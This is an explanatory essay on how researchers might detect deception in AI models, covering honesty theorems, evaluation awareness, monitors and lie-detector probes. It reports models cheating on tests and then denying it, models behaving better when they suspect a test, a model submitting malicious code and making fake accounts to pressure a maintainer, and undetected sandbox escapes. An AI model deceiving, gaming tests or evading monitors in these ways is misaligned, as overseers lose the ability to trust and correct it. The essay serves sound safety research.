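The honest reply still gets the highest reward when the evaluator's mistakes are random, but not when developers have been persuaded of a false answer. The theorem is that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest, because it gives the evaluator's answer where that differs from its own belief. Friedl and colleagues call such an agent an evaluation simulator.

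The theorem describes agents that are optimal for the reward, but a real model may not be optimal. In experiments by Burns and colleagues, strong models trained on a weaker model's labels avoided some but not all of its errors. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) discuss these experiments in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* and suggest that the remaining errors are the systematic ones, such as rewarding agreement with the user, which are also the errors the theorem is about.

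### Evaluators who are always right in training

The obvious remedy is to train only on cases that the developers can label correctly. Friedl and colleagues prove that this isn't enough to guarantee honesty. The argument has four steps:

1. The evaluator's verdict matches the truth throughout training. A reward for telling the truth and a reward for agreeing with the evaluator therefore have the same best policies there.
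2. Consider an agent that is optimal for agreeing with the evaluator in every possible situation. It also earns the maximum score in training.
3. In some situation outside training, the evaluator is wrong. The agent repeats the evaluator's mistake, even though it has a correct model of the world.
4. If training is indifferent between robustly capable agents, it may therefore produce this one.

The last step depends heavily on indifference. Friedl and colleagues call a training strategy indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may produce either. So the theorem establishes that the developers have no guarantee of an honest reporter, but it doesn't give the probability of a dishonest one. A method that produced an honest reporter 999 times in 1,000 would be consistent with the theorem.

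Friedl and colleagues also summarise the result without this condition, claiming that no strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce honesty. This claim is broader than what they prove. Two strategies can use the same feedback and still favour different agents, because learning algorithms have biases that don't come from the feedback. For example, Harris and colleagues cite evidence that neural networks tend to learn simpler functions first. If developers knew that such a bias favoured honest reporters, the theorem would not apply.

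It's hard to see how developers would know whether they had trained a reporter that states its beliefs or one that simulates the evaluator. Preferring the simpler option already failed to pick out the right goal from behavioural evidence, and here it could favour either reporter. Predicting a thoughtful evaluator might require a detailed model of her, which would make simulation the more complicated option. But if she replies "evidence" whenever she sees a derivation, simulating her takes one short rule. Developers could base the reward on the reporter's activations as well as its replies, but they would then have to know which activations represent its beliefs.

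The other important assumption is that the agent and the developers share a set of variables, and that each question refers to exactly one of them. This rules out what Christiano, Cotra and Xu called ontology mismatch. A network may have no variable for "deferred to the professor", only many features that partly overlap with it. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that it is then unclear what an honest answer would be. The assumption makes the reporter's task easier, so the impossibility result doesn't depend on any difficulty in translating between the agent's variables and the developers'. The positive result, that honest and truthful replies can coincide, is less secure if the variables differ.

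### A predictor without an evaluator

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes Scientist AI, a system whose training does not involve anyone's approval. Much of the work comes from the research organisation LawZero. The system's central part, the Predictor, receives a statement and some context and returns a probability. Training moves that probability towards the Bayesian posterior, given a prior and a fixed dataset. It never favours a Predictor for the effects its answers would have on the world.

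Without an evaluator to please, the main risk comes from the data. Most text consists of people's claims, so a system that learns to predict text might learn what people would say about a subject instead of what is true of it. The design therefore requires a label on every record in the dataset:

- A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a program or a proved statement.
- A communication act records that a named source said something at a certain time and place, without implying that it was true.

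Most records count as communication acts. For instance, the dataset would contain the fact that the Flat Earth Society's website claimed in 2025 that the Earth accelerates upwards at 9.8 m/s², but not the claim itself. A model's chain of thought would presumably be a communication act too.

The truth of each claim then becomes a latent variable. A second component, the Explainer, proposes latent statements that might account for a record, and the Predictor assigns probabilities to them. If a model wrote "I chose A because the passage supports it", the Explainer has to propose that the model did choose A for that reason. It might also propose that the model chose A because of the professor.

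Suppose the Predictor initially assigns a probability of 30% to the passage and 70% to the professor, and gives the model a 90% chance of writing this sentence in the first case and an 80% chance in the second. The total probability of the sentence is 0.27 + 0.56 = 0.83. After seeing it, the Predictor should raise the probability of the passage to 0.27/0.83, or 33%. The model's own explanation is very weak evidence because the model would probably have written it in either case.

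Training adjusts the probabilities that the Predictor assigns to latent statements so that those statements explain the records well. The Predictor can therefore learn about the truth of claims that nobody has labelled. A monitor would query it with "Did the model choose A because of the professor?" rather than a question about what a researcher would say, which would reveal only the researcher's likely answer.

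### What ties a statement to its meaning

The Predictor might still attach the wrong meaning to the monitor's question. It could internally treat "the model deferred to the professor" as "a researcher would say that the model deferred to the professor", which would make it an evaluation simulator.

Bengio and colleagues argue that coherence across many contexts will usually prevent this. The same statement has to help explain paraphrases, translations, measurements, logical consequences, contradictions and claims from many sources. A wrong meaning might fit some of these records, but the Predictor would need exceptions to fit the rest, and these would make the explanation longer and therefore less probable under the prior.

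The argument is quite strong for statements that measurements can test. If "compound C is toxic" meant "chemists say that C is toxic", laboratory results would conflict with that meaning whenever the chemists were wrong. The argument is much weaker for statements about an agent's reasons. Bengio and colleagues class agents' intentions, thoughts and beliefs as unobservable, so the dataset will never contain a factual observation of what a model intended.

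Logical coherence can't fully replace the missing measurements. A researcher might have a definite opinion on every question and never contradict herself. If x implies y, then "she would conclude x" implies "she would conclude y". She can't conclude both x and its opposite, and her conclusion stays the same if x is translated into French. The statement "she would conclude x" therefore passes the same logical tests as x itself. The two can be distinguished only where the data show that she is wrong.

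That leaves the preference for short explanations. Plausibly, "x" is usually shorter than "she would conclude x", because the second also needs a description of her. But this is an expectation about how one particular system will learn, and it is least secure where a simple rule predicts her conclusions.

Bengio and colleagues present these semantic claims as assumptions and suggest ways to test them. Researchers could ask the Predictor a factual question, ask it what people say about the same question, and compare the replies. They could also check whether its answers stay the same across paraphrases and translations, and whether they contradict each other. A Predictor that failed these tests would clearly have the wrong meanings. But one that simulated a consistent researcher could pass the consistency checks. Comparing the replies would reveal the simulation only if the simulated researcher's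 answer differed from what the people in the question say.

### What is proved about Scientist AI

The paper contains theorems as well as informal arguments, and the theorems depend on premises that nobody has yet established for a working system.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The exact posterior has no preference between futures that the prior treats as equivalent | Proved |
| Confident replies that the posterior does not support become rare | Proved, if the Predictor converges to the posterior on the questions people ask |
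| Training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor | A bound is proved, but its size is unknown |
| The best explanations of the data include facts about the world as well as claims | Assumed, with informal arguments |
| The Predictor understands statements in their intended sense | Assumed, with informal arguments |
| Records carry the correct labels | Required of the design, with no algorithm yet |
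| Only the exact posterior minimises the training loss | Required of the design |

The proof of the result about confident replies is only a few lines long because it assumes the difficult part, that the Predictor converges to the posterior. Suppose a reply counts as a failure when the Predictor gives more than 95% but the posterior is below 90%. The two numbers then differ by more than 5 percentage points in every failure. Convergence makes differences this large rare, so failures become rare too.

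The bound on dangerous Predictors has a similar form. A Predictor is dangerous if deploying it would raise the risk of a specified harm by more than a set amount, even with a guardrail that withholds risky answers. At any point in training, the probability that the Predictor is dangerous is at most C × R. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among untrained ones with about the same loss, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the bound would be one in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers should be small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, but they acknowledge that neither can be computed directly in practice.

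### Ambiguity that survives unlimited data

Suppose every assumption holds, and a monitor queries the Predictor about which of the two goals from earlier the model has, agreeing with authorities or answering correctly while trusting professors. If both goals predict the same records, the data don't change the odds between them. With a prior of 60% on the first goal, a perfect Predictor would report 60% for the first.

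More data of the same kind would not help. Bengio and colleagues require the dataset to become as informative about the world's causal structure as all the observable variables together, but this doesn't cover differences that no observable variable reveals. They note that some causal models can't be distinguished in their framework. For example, a model that computes an object's mass in pounds from its mass in kilograms can't be distinguished from one that does the reverse.

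The Predictor can get the probability right even though the goal itself is unobservable. Given the prior and the data, "the posterior is between 55% and 65%" is a mathematical statement that is either true or false. If the Predictor's estimate is 60% and its error is at most 5 points, the statement is true. More computing power would shrink the error and let the Predictor report a narrower range, but it would not move the answer towards 0% or 100%.

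The accuracy of the 60% also depends on the prior. Suppose that among models with records like these, only 20% want to agree with authorities. The Predictor's reports would be 40 points too high on average, and nothing in the records would reveal the error. So calling the posterior calibrated doesn't mean its probabilities about intentions match real frequencies.

An accurate report of ambiguity is still much more useful than a confident reply from an evaluation simulator. A monitor that treats both explanations as possible can look for an experiment that distinguishes them and act cautiously in the meantime. In Scientist AI, the guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the estimated risk of harm too much, and an unresolved chance of a hostile motive adds to that estimate.

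### Do the impossibility results cover Scientist AI?

Friedl and colleagues state that their results also apply to systems that are not agents, and give the 2025 version of the Scientist AI proposal as an example. Francis Rhys Ward co-wrote both their paper and the 2026 paper on Scientist AI, so the two papers do not come from opposing camps.

The theorem about predictable mistakes doesn't apply directly, because it requires a reward that depends on an evaluator's verdict. Scientist AI's dataset does include people's predictable mistakes, but as communication acts. The Predictor has to explain why people made them, and has no training incentive to treat them as true.

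The impossibility theorem assumes that a reporter that tells the truth and one that simulates the evaluator score equally well in training. Bengio and colleagues rule this out by requiring, for every question in a large family, a loss that only the exact posterior minimises. If developers could build such a loss, two perfectly trained Predictors would never disagree.

But this moves the difficulty into the prior. An unobservable statement has a unique posterior only because the prior connects it to observable statements in a particular way. A prior that connects "the model deferred" to researchers' opinions also gives a unique posterior, and a Predictor that matched that posterior perfectly would still be simulating researchers. Friedl and colleagues' argument therefore applies to the choice between such priors, unless coherence and brevity do select the intended one.

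The two papers also define honesty differently. Friedl and colleagues call a reply honest if it matches the reporter's own belief, while Bengio and colleagues require that it approximate the posterior and that no preference about consequences has influenced it. A Predictor could satisfy the second definition even if its replies left out conclusions contained in its hidden layers. Bengio and colleagues accept this possibility and say that their design only partly solves the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. The Explainer can reveal beliefs that the system can put into words, but some beliefs might have no verbal form.

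### Reading feedback through the evaluator's beliefs

If developers keep human evaluators, they might at least correct for what those evaluators fail to notice. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Some gave positive feedback when the hand was only in front of the ball. Anyone who knew that these evaluators believed the hand had grasped the ball could interpret their feedback as approval of grasping.

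Lang and Forré describe an AI's behaviour with a list of features. The evaluator assigns a value to each feature, and her feedback is the sum of these values, each weighted by how strong she believes the feature to be. The behaviour's true worth is the same sum weighted by the features' actual strengths. They ask whether her feedback determines the true worth of everything the AI might do.

The remaining ambiguity is

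Λ(ker(𝓔) ∩ 𝒱),

where 𝒱 is the set of values she could possibly hold, 𝓔 turns values into feedback, and Λ turns values into true worth. The kernel, ker(𝓔), contains every change in her values that would leave all her feedback the same. The ambiguity vanishes exactly when each such change within 𝒱 also leaves the true worth of all behaviour the same. A sufficient condition is coverage: the features of any possible behaviour must be a weighted sum of feature combinations that she believed she saw.

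One of their examples is computer code with security vulnerabilities. Suppose an evaluator values working code at 3 and a vulnerability at −10. If she misses the vulnerability in a working program, she gives the program a 3, just as she would if she valued vulnerabilities at +10. If she never notices a vulnerability in any program, her feedback fits both values, and a system trained on it might learn to add vulnerabilities. But if she notices the vulnerability in another working program, her score of −7 shows that she values a vulnerability at −10. The vulnerability she missed then does no harm, as long as the developers know that she missed it.

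Because it is hard for developers to know what a human evaluator missed, Lang and Forré let them use a substitute model of her beliefs. The substitute has to cover the true model, meaning that it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true model can. If the substitute also leaves no ambiguity about the values, it leads to the correct ones. Lang and Forré suggest building substitutes from the internal features of large AI models.

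This method recovers the evaluator's values, whereas a monitor is meant to recover the AI's beliefs. It also requires knowing the actual features of each behaviour. To use it on the hinted question, developers would have to know when the model had really followed the hint, which is what they wanted to learn from the reporter.

### Telling the model who is judging

Harris and colleagues put a description of the evaluator into the training prompt. The model learns how to respond to evaluators with various weaknesses, and after training the developers describe an evaluator without those weaknesses. They hope the model will then use knowledge that it had no reason to reveal to weaker evaluators.

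In one experiment, a model judged whether a user's answer to a simple addition problem was correct. Rejecting a wrong answer earned 1 point, while agreeing with it earned between 0.5 and 1.5 points, depending on the evaluator's suggestibility, which the prompt stated. After training, the researchers set suggestibility to zero, a level the model had never seen.

The model trained with the descriptions had a false agreement rate of 21.6%, compared with 47.9% for one trained without them and 47.6% for one trained with shuffled descriptions. The method worked well in six of nine training runs, but the model remained sycophantic in the other three. In a second experiment, on political questions, the method raised even-handedness from 49.8% to 64.8% despite biased training data, although the model had scored 82.0% before this training.

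The arithmetic result is encouraging, but it tests a fairly small extrapolation. Whenever agreeing with a wrong answer scored less than 1 point, the truthful reply already scored highest, so the training examples included evaluators who preferred the truth. Developers who ask about a model's reasons may have no such evaluator. The model would then have to learn what a perfect judge would accept using only examples in which every judge could be fooled.

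### Models with known hidden knowledge

To check whether a method finds hidden knowledge, researchers can build models that have some. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues trained 96 models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic error when it contained Bob. In the addition task, for example, the models learned to accept Bob's sums if the first digit was one too high, such as 23 + 45 = 78.

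The researchers then trained linear probes on the activations from Alice's prompts. In those prompts, the correct answer and the model's answer were nearly always the same, so a probe could learn to detect either. This is a small-scale example of the ambiguity in the impossibility theorem. Bob's prompts showed which of the two a probe had learned, and probes on the middle layers mostly continued to report the correct answer. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance. When the researchers trained it on Alice's easy questions and tested it on Bob's hard ones, it recovered 75%.

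These results are good evidence that learning can favour the truth even when the training cases don't require it. How reliably it does so depends on the method and the layer. Probes on later layers generalised less predictably. Two methods that learn without labels look for a direction in the activations along which a statement and its negation receive opposite values. They recovered 54% of the gap on average when fitted to Alice's easy questions, but 15% and 36% when fitted to all the questions, including Bob's. Neither method identified which end of its direction meant "true", so the researchers had to use labelled examples to determine this.

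Mallen and colleagues also built an anomaly detector, which learned the normal pattern of probe outputs from Alice's easy questions. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with a score of 0.95, where guessing gives 0.5. The detector might have succeeded partly by recognising an unfamiliar context, because every untruthful answer came with Bob's name in the prompt instead of Alice's.

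The experiments were also easier for the probes than a deployed model might be. The models had probably learned much of the relevant knowledge before the researchers taught them Bob's errors, and the training on those errors changed them only slightly. A model trained throughout to satisfy a fallible evaluator might store the truth in a form that is harder to extract. The hidden facts were also ones that researchers could check, such as sums. To train a probe for whether a model had deferred to a professor, researchers would need cases where they knew the model's reasons, and the model might not represent its reasons at all.

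## What does non-uniqueness mean for detecting deception?

A monitor that looks for deception needs to answer only a narrow question, such as whether the model intended to mislead its reader, rather than recover the model's whole rationale. Here, a model intends to mislead when it writes a text because it expects the text to give the reader a false belief.

Suppose the model gives the hinted answer and writes a derivation from the passage. At least four explanations fit this transcript:

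| Explanation | Does the text misstate the reason? | Did the model intend to mislead? |
|---|---|---|
| It followed the passage | No | No |
| It followed the hint, and wrote a derivation out of habit | Yes | No |
| It followed the hint to agree with an authority, and wrote a derivation to hide this | Yes | Yes |
| It followed the hint because it trusts professors, and wrote a derivation to hide this | Yes | Yes |

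An intention to mislead is identifiable exactly when every explanation in the equivalence class has the same answer in the last column. The monitor can then report that answer without choosing between the explanations.

The transcript alone is consistent with all four explanations. If the monitor deletes the hint, reruns the model several times and always gets the other option, it can rule out the first. Under the other three, the text misstates the reason for the answer, so the monitor can report a misstated reason. If it then finds a line in the chain of thought where the model writes that the user must not learn about the hint, habit becomes an unlikely explanation. The last two explanations still give the model different goals, which behaviour alone could not distinguish, but both include an intention to mislead. The monitor can therefore report deception without knowing why the model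 followed the professor.

### Ranges and abstention

When the explanations disagree, the monitor can often still give a range for the share of deceptive cases. Suppose it has 200 cases in which the hint decided the answer but the text attributes it to the passage. Further evidence shows concealment in 60 of them and habit in 40, and leaves the other 100 unresolved. The share of deceptive cases is then between 30% (60 of 200) and 80% (160 of 200). More cases of the same kind would make these limits more precise but would not make them converge.

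In a study of cheating by AI agents, UK AISI treated the rates of cheating its monitor detected as lower bounds, because the monitor could still miss some cases. The researchers had revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then used cheating examples that people had identified by hand to estimate how many cases it missed.

A detected rate is a lower bound only if false alarms are rare. If a monitor flags a share d of runs, detects a share s of the real cases and wrongly flags a share f of the others, the true rate is

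r = (d − f) / (s − f).

Suppose a monitor flags 5% of runs as deceptive. If it flags at least 60% of deceptive runs and at most 1% of honest ones, the true rate of deception is between 4.0% and 8.3%. The lower limit is below 5% because some of the flags may be false.

Whether a range is narrow enough depends on the decision. Suppose that missing a deception is 20 times as bad as investigating needlessly. Investigating is then worthwhile whenever the probability of deception exceeds 1/21, or about 5%, so a range of 30% to 80% justifies it. If withdrawing the model needlessly is as bad as leaving a deceptive model in use, the threshold for withdrawal is 50%, which lies inside the range. The monitor should then abstain, report the range and look for an experiment that would narrow it. For instance, it could tell the model that the reader already knows about the hint. If the model wrote the derivation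 to hide the hint, it should now be less likely to write it.

If developers treat "unresolved" as "innocent", a monitor's abstention rewards a model for leaving ambiguous evidence. Developers can avoid this by limiting what the model may do until someone resolves the question.

### What an alarm shows

A monitor can also be uncertain when its evidence does distinguish deception from honesty. Suppose that 1% of a model's replies are deceptive, and that a detector flags 90% of deceptive replies and 5% of honest ones. Out of 10,000 replies:

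| | Replies | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Honest | 9,900 | 495 | 9,405 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms are correct, so a reply that the detector flags has about a 15% chance of being deceptive, compared with about 0.1% for a reply it doesn't flag.

More evidence can resolve this kind of uncertainty. An alarm multiplies the odds of deception by 0.90/0.05 = 18. If a second detector is equally accurate and its errors are independent of the first detector's, two alarms raise the probability of deception to 77%. But if the second detector also fires on half of the honest replies that triggered the first, its alarm multiplies the odds by only 1.8, and the probability rises to about 25%.

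### What a thousand clean tests show

Developers also look for deception by giving a model opportunities to misbehave. Suppose they run 1,000 tests and see no misbehaviour. A policy that misbehaves in 1% of tests would produce this result with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, so the tests nearly rule it out. But a policy that always behaves well would produce this result with certainty, and so would a policy that behaves well whenever someone tests it and misbehaves only in real use. If the odds between these two policies were 18:1 before the tests, they are still 18:1 afterwards.

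A model can benefit from this without recognising every test. Suppose it recognises 99% of tests and misbehaves in 1% of the rest. It then misbehaves in one test in 10,000 and has a 90% chance of passing all 1,000. Developers would need about 30,000 clean tests to reduce the odds that they have this model rather than a well-behaved one by a factor of 20.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, calls the general problem normative indistinguishability. It arises when different hypotheses about a model's alignment, meaning whether it reliably acts as intended, predict the same distribution of everything an evaluator can observe. The theorem makes three assumptions:

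- **Finite tests.** The evaluator sees the model's behaviour only in a finite set of interactions.
- **Conditional behaviour.** The candidates include models whose behaviour depends on some signal correlated with testing, such as the format of a prompt.
- **Hidden divergence.** Two candidates behave identically in all the tested interactions, whatever value the signal takes there, but differently in some others.

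No behavioural test within that set can then distinguish the two candidates, because every test transcript is equally probable under both.

The proof follows almost directly from the third assumption, which is that the tests can't separate the two candidates. The second assumption isn't strictly necessary, since a model that can't recognise tests could also behave differently on an input nobody has tried. But recognition makes the third assumption plausible, because a single rule, "behave well when tested", covers every new test the model can recognise.

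Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with simulated agents that cross a grid containing lava. Guardrails always mark the bridge in tests but are present only half the time in deployment. One agent always avoids the lava, while the other takes a dangerous shortcut when it sees too few guardrails. Over 100,000 test episodes, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In deployment, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%.

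### Objections to the theorem

One objection to the theorem is that no finite set of observations settles what will happen in unobserved cases, yet engineers still certify bridges and doctors still approve drugs. The usual justification is that the observed cases are a fair sample of the rest. If reviewers pick 3,000 real conversations at random and find no misbehaviour, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%. A test that the model can recognise is not a fair sample, because the model may behave differently when it is being tested.

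This also suggests that reviewers should choose conversations after they have taken place, so that nothing in the model's input can reveal which ones they will choose. This is only a partial remedy, because any harm has already happened by then, the reviewers have to be able to recognise misbehaviour, and future conversations may differ from past ones.

Another objection is that training favours simple policies, and "behave well only when tested" is more complicated than "behave well". In reply, Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on about 1,500 examples. It learned to output "refuse" when the system prompt indicated evaluation and "comply" when the prompt indicated deployment. On new questions with the system prompts used in training, it followed the rule every time.

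This shows that a model can easily learn such a switch when the training examples directly teach it, but not that ordinary training would produce one. The switch was also fragile. With 2,880 reworded system prompts, the model gave the intended label only 15.9% of the time. Two-thirds of its outputs contained no valid label, and all but one of the rest were "refuse", whichever setting the prompt described. An evaluator who varied the wording would have noticed that something was wrong.

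Santos-Grueiro adds that passing a test is not evidence of deception, and that tests remain useful for finding failures. The theorem also covers models that behave differently in deployment because they are brittle rather than strategic, so even a proven gap between test and deployment behaviour would not show an intention to mislead.

### When tests do constrain behaviour

The theorem has a positive counterpart. Let R say whether an interaction is a test or real use, with each equally likely, and let Z be everything the model can observe. The model's action depends on R only through Z, so the action can't carry more information about R than Z does. If V is the total variation distance between the model's behaviour in tests and in deployment, then

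V ≤ √(2 I(Z; R)),

where I(Z; R) is the mutual information in nats. V also limits how far the rate of any particular behaviour, such as lying, can differ between the two settings. The table works this out for a single cue that is equally reliable in both.

| How often the cue is right | Information about the setting | Largest gap the bound allows |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.0002 nats | 2 percentage points |
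| 60% | 0.020 nats | 20 points |
| 75% | 0.131 nats | 51 points |
| 95% | 0.495 nats | 99 points |

Tests can support conclusions about deployment, but they have to be very realistic. A gap of 2 percentage points would allow a model that never lies in tests to lie in 20,000 of a million real conversations. The leakage is also hard to measure, because even if a classifier can't distinguish tests from real use, the model may notice cues that the classifier missed.

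The other option is to add evidence. Santos-Grueiro notes that two models with identical behaviour can be distinguished if their activations follow different distributions in some of the tested interactions. A monitor would still need an anchor to identify which pattern belongs to the well-behaved model, and Santos-Grueiro doesn't claim that current interpretability tools can provide a guarantee.

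### How often models suspect a test

Current models often suspect they are being tested. In pre-release tests for AISI's December 2026 report on monitoring, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网科技. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found in its own tests that agents wrote much less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching.

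The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, privately considered the possibility of a test in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural tests. The rate was highest in the scenarios most relevant to losing control of an AI, such as resisting shutdown. The two figures come from different tests, so their difference doesn't measure a trend. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Neo Research found that two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, can also recognise tests.

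A model's suspicion that it is being tested is harmless if the model behaves the same way regardless. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) calls this evaluation invariance and discusses an Anthropic measure that comes closer to capturing it. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores whether the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. The share of transcripts that reached the threshold was 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2.

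Cheema objects that these figures don't show how the choices changed or by how much. They also rest on a judge's reading of internal evidence. To establish that awareness caused a choice, someone would have to change the awareness and see whether the choice changed.

### Does suspicion change behaviour?

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried a simple version of that experiment in an environment designed to tempt models to cheat. Adding one line, which said that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The rate for Fable 5.1 barely moved, from 57% to 53%. The work took only a couple of days and peralice calls it tentative, but the drop for Fable 5.2 is large.

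The 34% is not an estimate of how often the model would cheat in real use. The environment was an obvious trap even without the added line, so the model may already have suspected a test in some of those runs.

OpenAI's results make it even harder to predict real behaviour from tests. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models on long tasks in which an agent has to decide how to respond to a warning, restriction or obstacle. All six did worse in evaluations than in comparable production situations. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the evaluation was testing.

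Hsu and Arnesen then changed the prompt. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the correct objective or an incorrect one changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions. This may explain part of the contrast with peralice's experiment, where the added line also revealed that the benchmark measured behaviour. In any case, developers can't correct a test result by assuming that real behaviour is always worse.

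### A disputed case

An incident in July 2026 shows that several explanations can remain possible after a detailed investigation. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos 5, during a cybersecurity evaluation, submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted.

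Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulation. The model often used invalid justifications to argue that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers.

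The model may have sincerely but carelessly believed the people were simulated. It may have decided to attack and written the claim as an excuse. Or it may have had no stable belief, and judged the question differently when asked than when acting. Its answer to the direct question doesn't show which explanation is right, because that answer comes from a separate run and may not reflect what influenced the attack.

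Under all three explanations, the model attacked without good reason to think the attack was harmless. An evaluator can report this without deciding whether the model was deceiving anyone. Järviniemi and colleagues likewise recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure, even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

Newer models behaved better in these tests, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. Either better training or greater awareness of being tested could explain fewer attacks. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could vary how artificial the scenario looks, or suppress the model's internal representation of being tested and see whether the attacks return.

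### Omitted reasons and false ones

A monitor can check a false reason. If a model writes that it chose A because of the passage, changing the passage should change its answer. If it writes that it never opened the answer key, the monitor can check that against the log of its actions. If the model just leaves out the real reason, there is no claim about it to check, so the monitor has to find the missing influence some other way.

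A model's silence about an influence is usually weak evidence that the influence was absent. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model used a hint, and that it mentions 40% of the hints it uses and none of those it ignores. If its text doesn't mention the hint, the probability that it used the hint falls only to 37.5%. If the model mentioned 90% of the hints it used, the probability would fall to 9%. The monitor therefore has to know how often the model mentions this kind of influence when it is present. AISI's tests suggest that models' reporting is becoming less dependable. Recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when asked, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

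When a model's reasoning is uninformative, a monitor has to rely on the model's actions. AISI tested this by asking models to escape from simulated sandboxes, isolated environments that limit what an agent can reach, while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 without its safeguards escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of its attempts, 凤凰网科技 reports. For earlier models, the figure was below 15%. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of runs, so the undetected escapes were about 16% of all its runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

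It is easier to show that a statement is false when there is a record. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models cheated in AISI tests on cybersecurity tasks, and most would not admit it when asked. In peralice's benchmark, some of Fable 5.2's solutions used different numbers from the ones the model said they used. The explanations were convincing enough that peralice first suspected the grader of raising false alarms. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something is wrong.

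Showing that a model's statement is false doesn't prove that the model intended to mislead. The model might have lost track of its own code, or produced a denial because denials usually follow such questions. To establish intent, the monitor also needs evidence that the model had the correct information when it wrote the statement, and that it wrote the statement because of its effect on the reader.

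### Testing a lie detector

Activations might supply that missing evidence. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (FAR.AI's Deception Team, 2026) defines a lie detector as any method that classifies whether a given statement is a lie for a given model. The team argues that strategic deception requires a model to keep track of both the truth and the fact that it is deceiving, so its activations should represent both. A reflexive "no" to "Are you misaligned?" would not require the model to track either.

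To test a detector, researchers need lies they know are lies. One way to get them is to build a model with a known secret. The FAR.AI team trained a model to use the word "incidentally" whenever it answered a physics question, and to deny having this goal unless someone gave a password. A monitor that questioned the model without the password got convincing denials. The model revealed the goal when given the password, so the team thinks it is reasonable to say the model knew its goal.

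The password shows that the model stores the information, but not that the information is active when the model denies the goal. Training may have taught the model to deny the goal reflexively, which is the case the team excludes from its argument. A detector could then fail on this model and still work on strategic lies, or succeed by recognising something peculiar to the training. Researchers could investigate this by removing the model's representation of the goal during a denial and checking whether the denial changes.

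Ordinary training data have a similar problem. Suppose researchers tell a model to lie about some facts and answer honestly about others, then train a probe to separate the two sets. The probe could learn any of these three properties:

| Case | The model represents the statement as false | The prompt asks for deception | The model intends to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies when told to | Yes | Yes | Yes |
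| Answers honestly | No | No | No |
| Writes a wrong option for a quiz | Yes | No | No |
| Lies unprompted to hide a shortcut | Yes | No | Yes |
| Misleads with carefully chosen truths | No | No | Yes |

The first two rows are the training data, and all three properties fit them perfectly. Even the first row is debatable, since a model that lies on instruction may be playing a part without trying to make anyone believe the lie. Testing the probe on the last three rows would show which property it has learned. Researchers can easily collect quiz questions for the third row, but for the last two they need cases of spontaneous deception where they already know the model's intent.

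This affects how likely an alarm is to indicate deception. Suppose the earlier detector actually responds to statements that the model represents as false, and 10% of replies in deployment contain such statements for innocent reasons, such as fiction or quizzes. Out of 10,000 replies, it would flag 90 deceptive ones, 900 of these innocent ones and 445 of the remaining 8,900. The chance that a flagged reply is deceptive would then be 6% instead of 15%, even though the detector's reported accuracy on its training cases was correct.

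The FAR.AI team acknowledges that a probe can pick out the wrong representation and generalise poorly, and calls for better validation and larger, more varied datasets. It also raises the possibility of testing statements that the model did not choose. Researchers could ask the model whether it had answered as a fully informed user would expect, write "yes" as its answer, and see whether the detector classifies this as a lie. It is not yet known whether this works. If it does, a lie classification would show that the model represents the "yes" as false, which would be useful evidence of a problem. But because the researchers wrote the answer, the result could not show that the model intended to mislead anyone with it.

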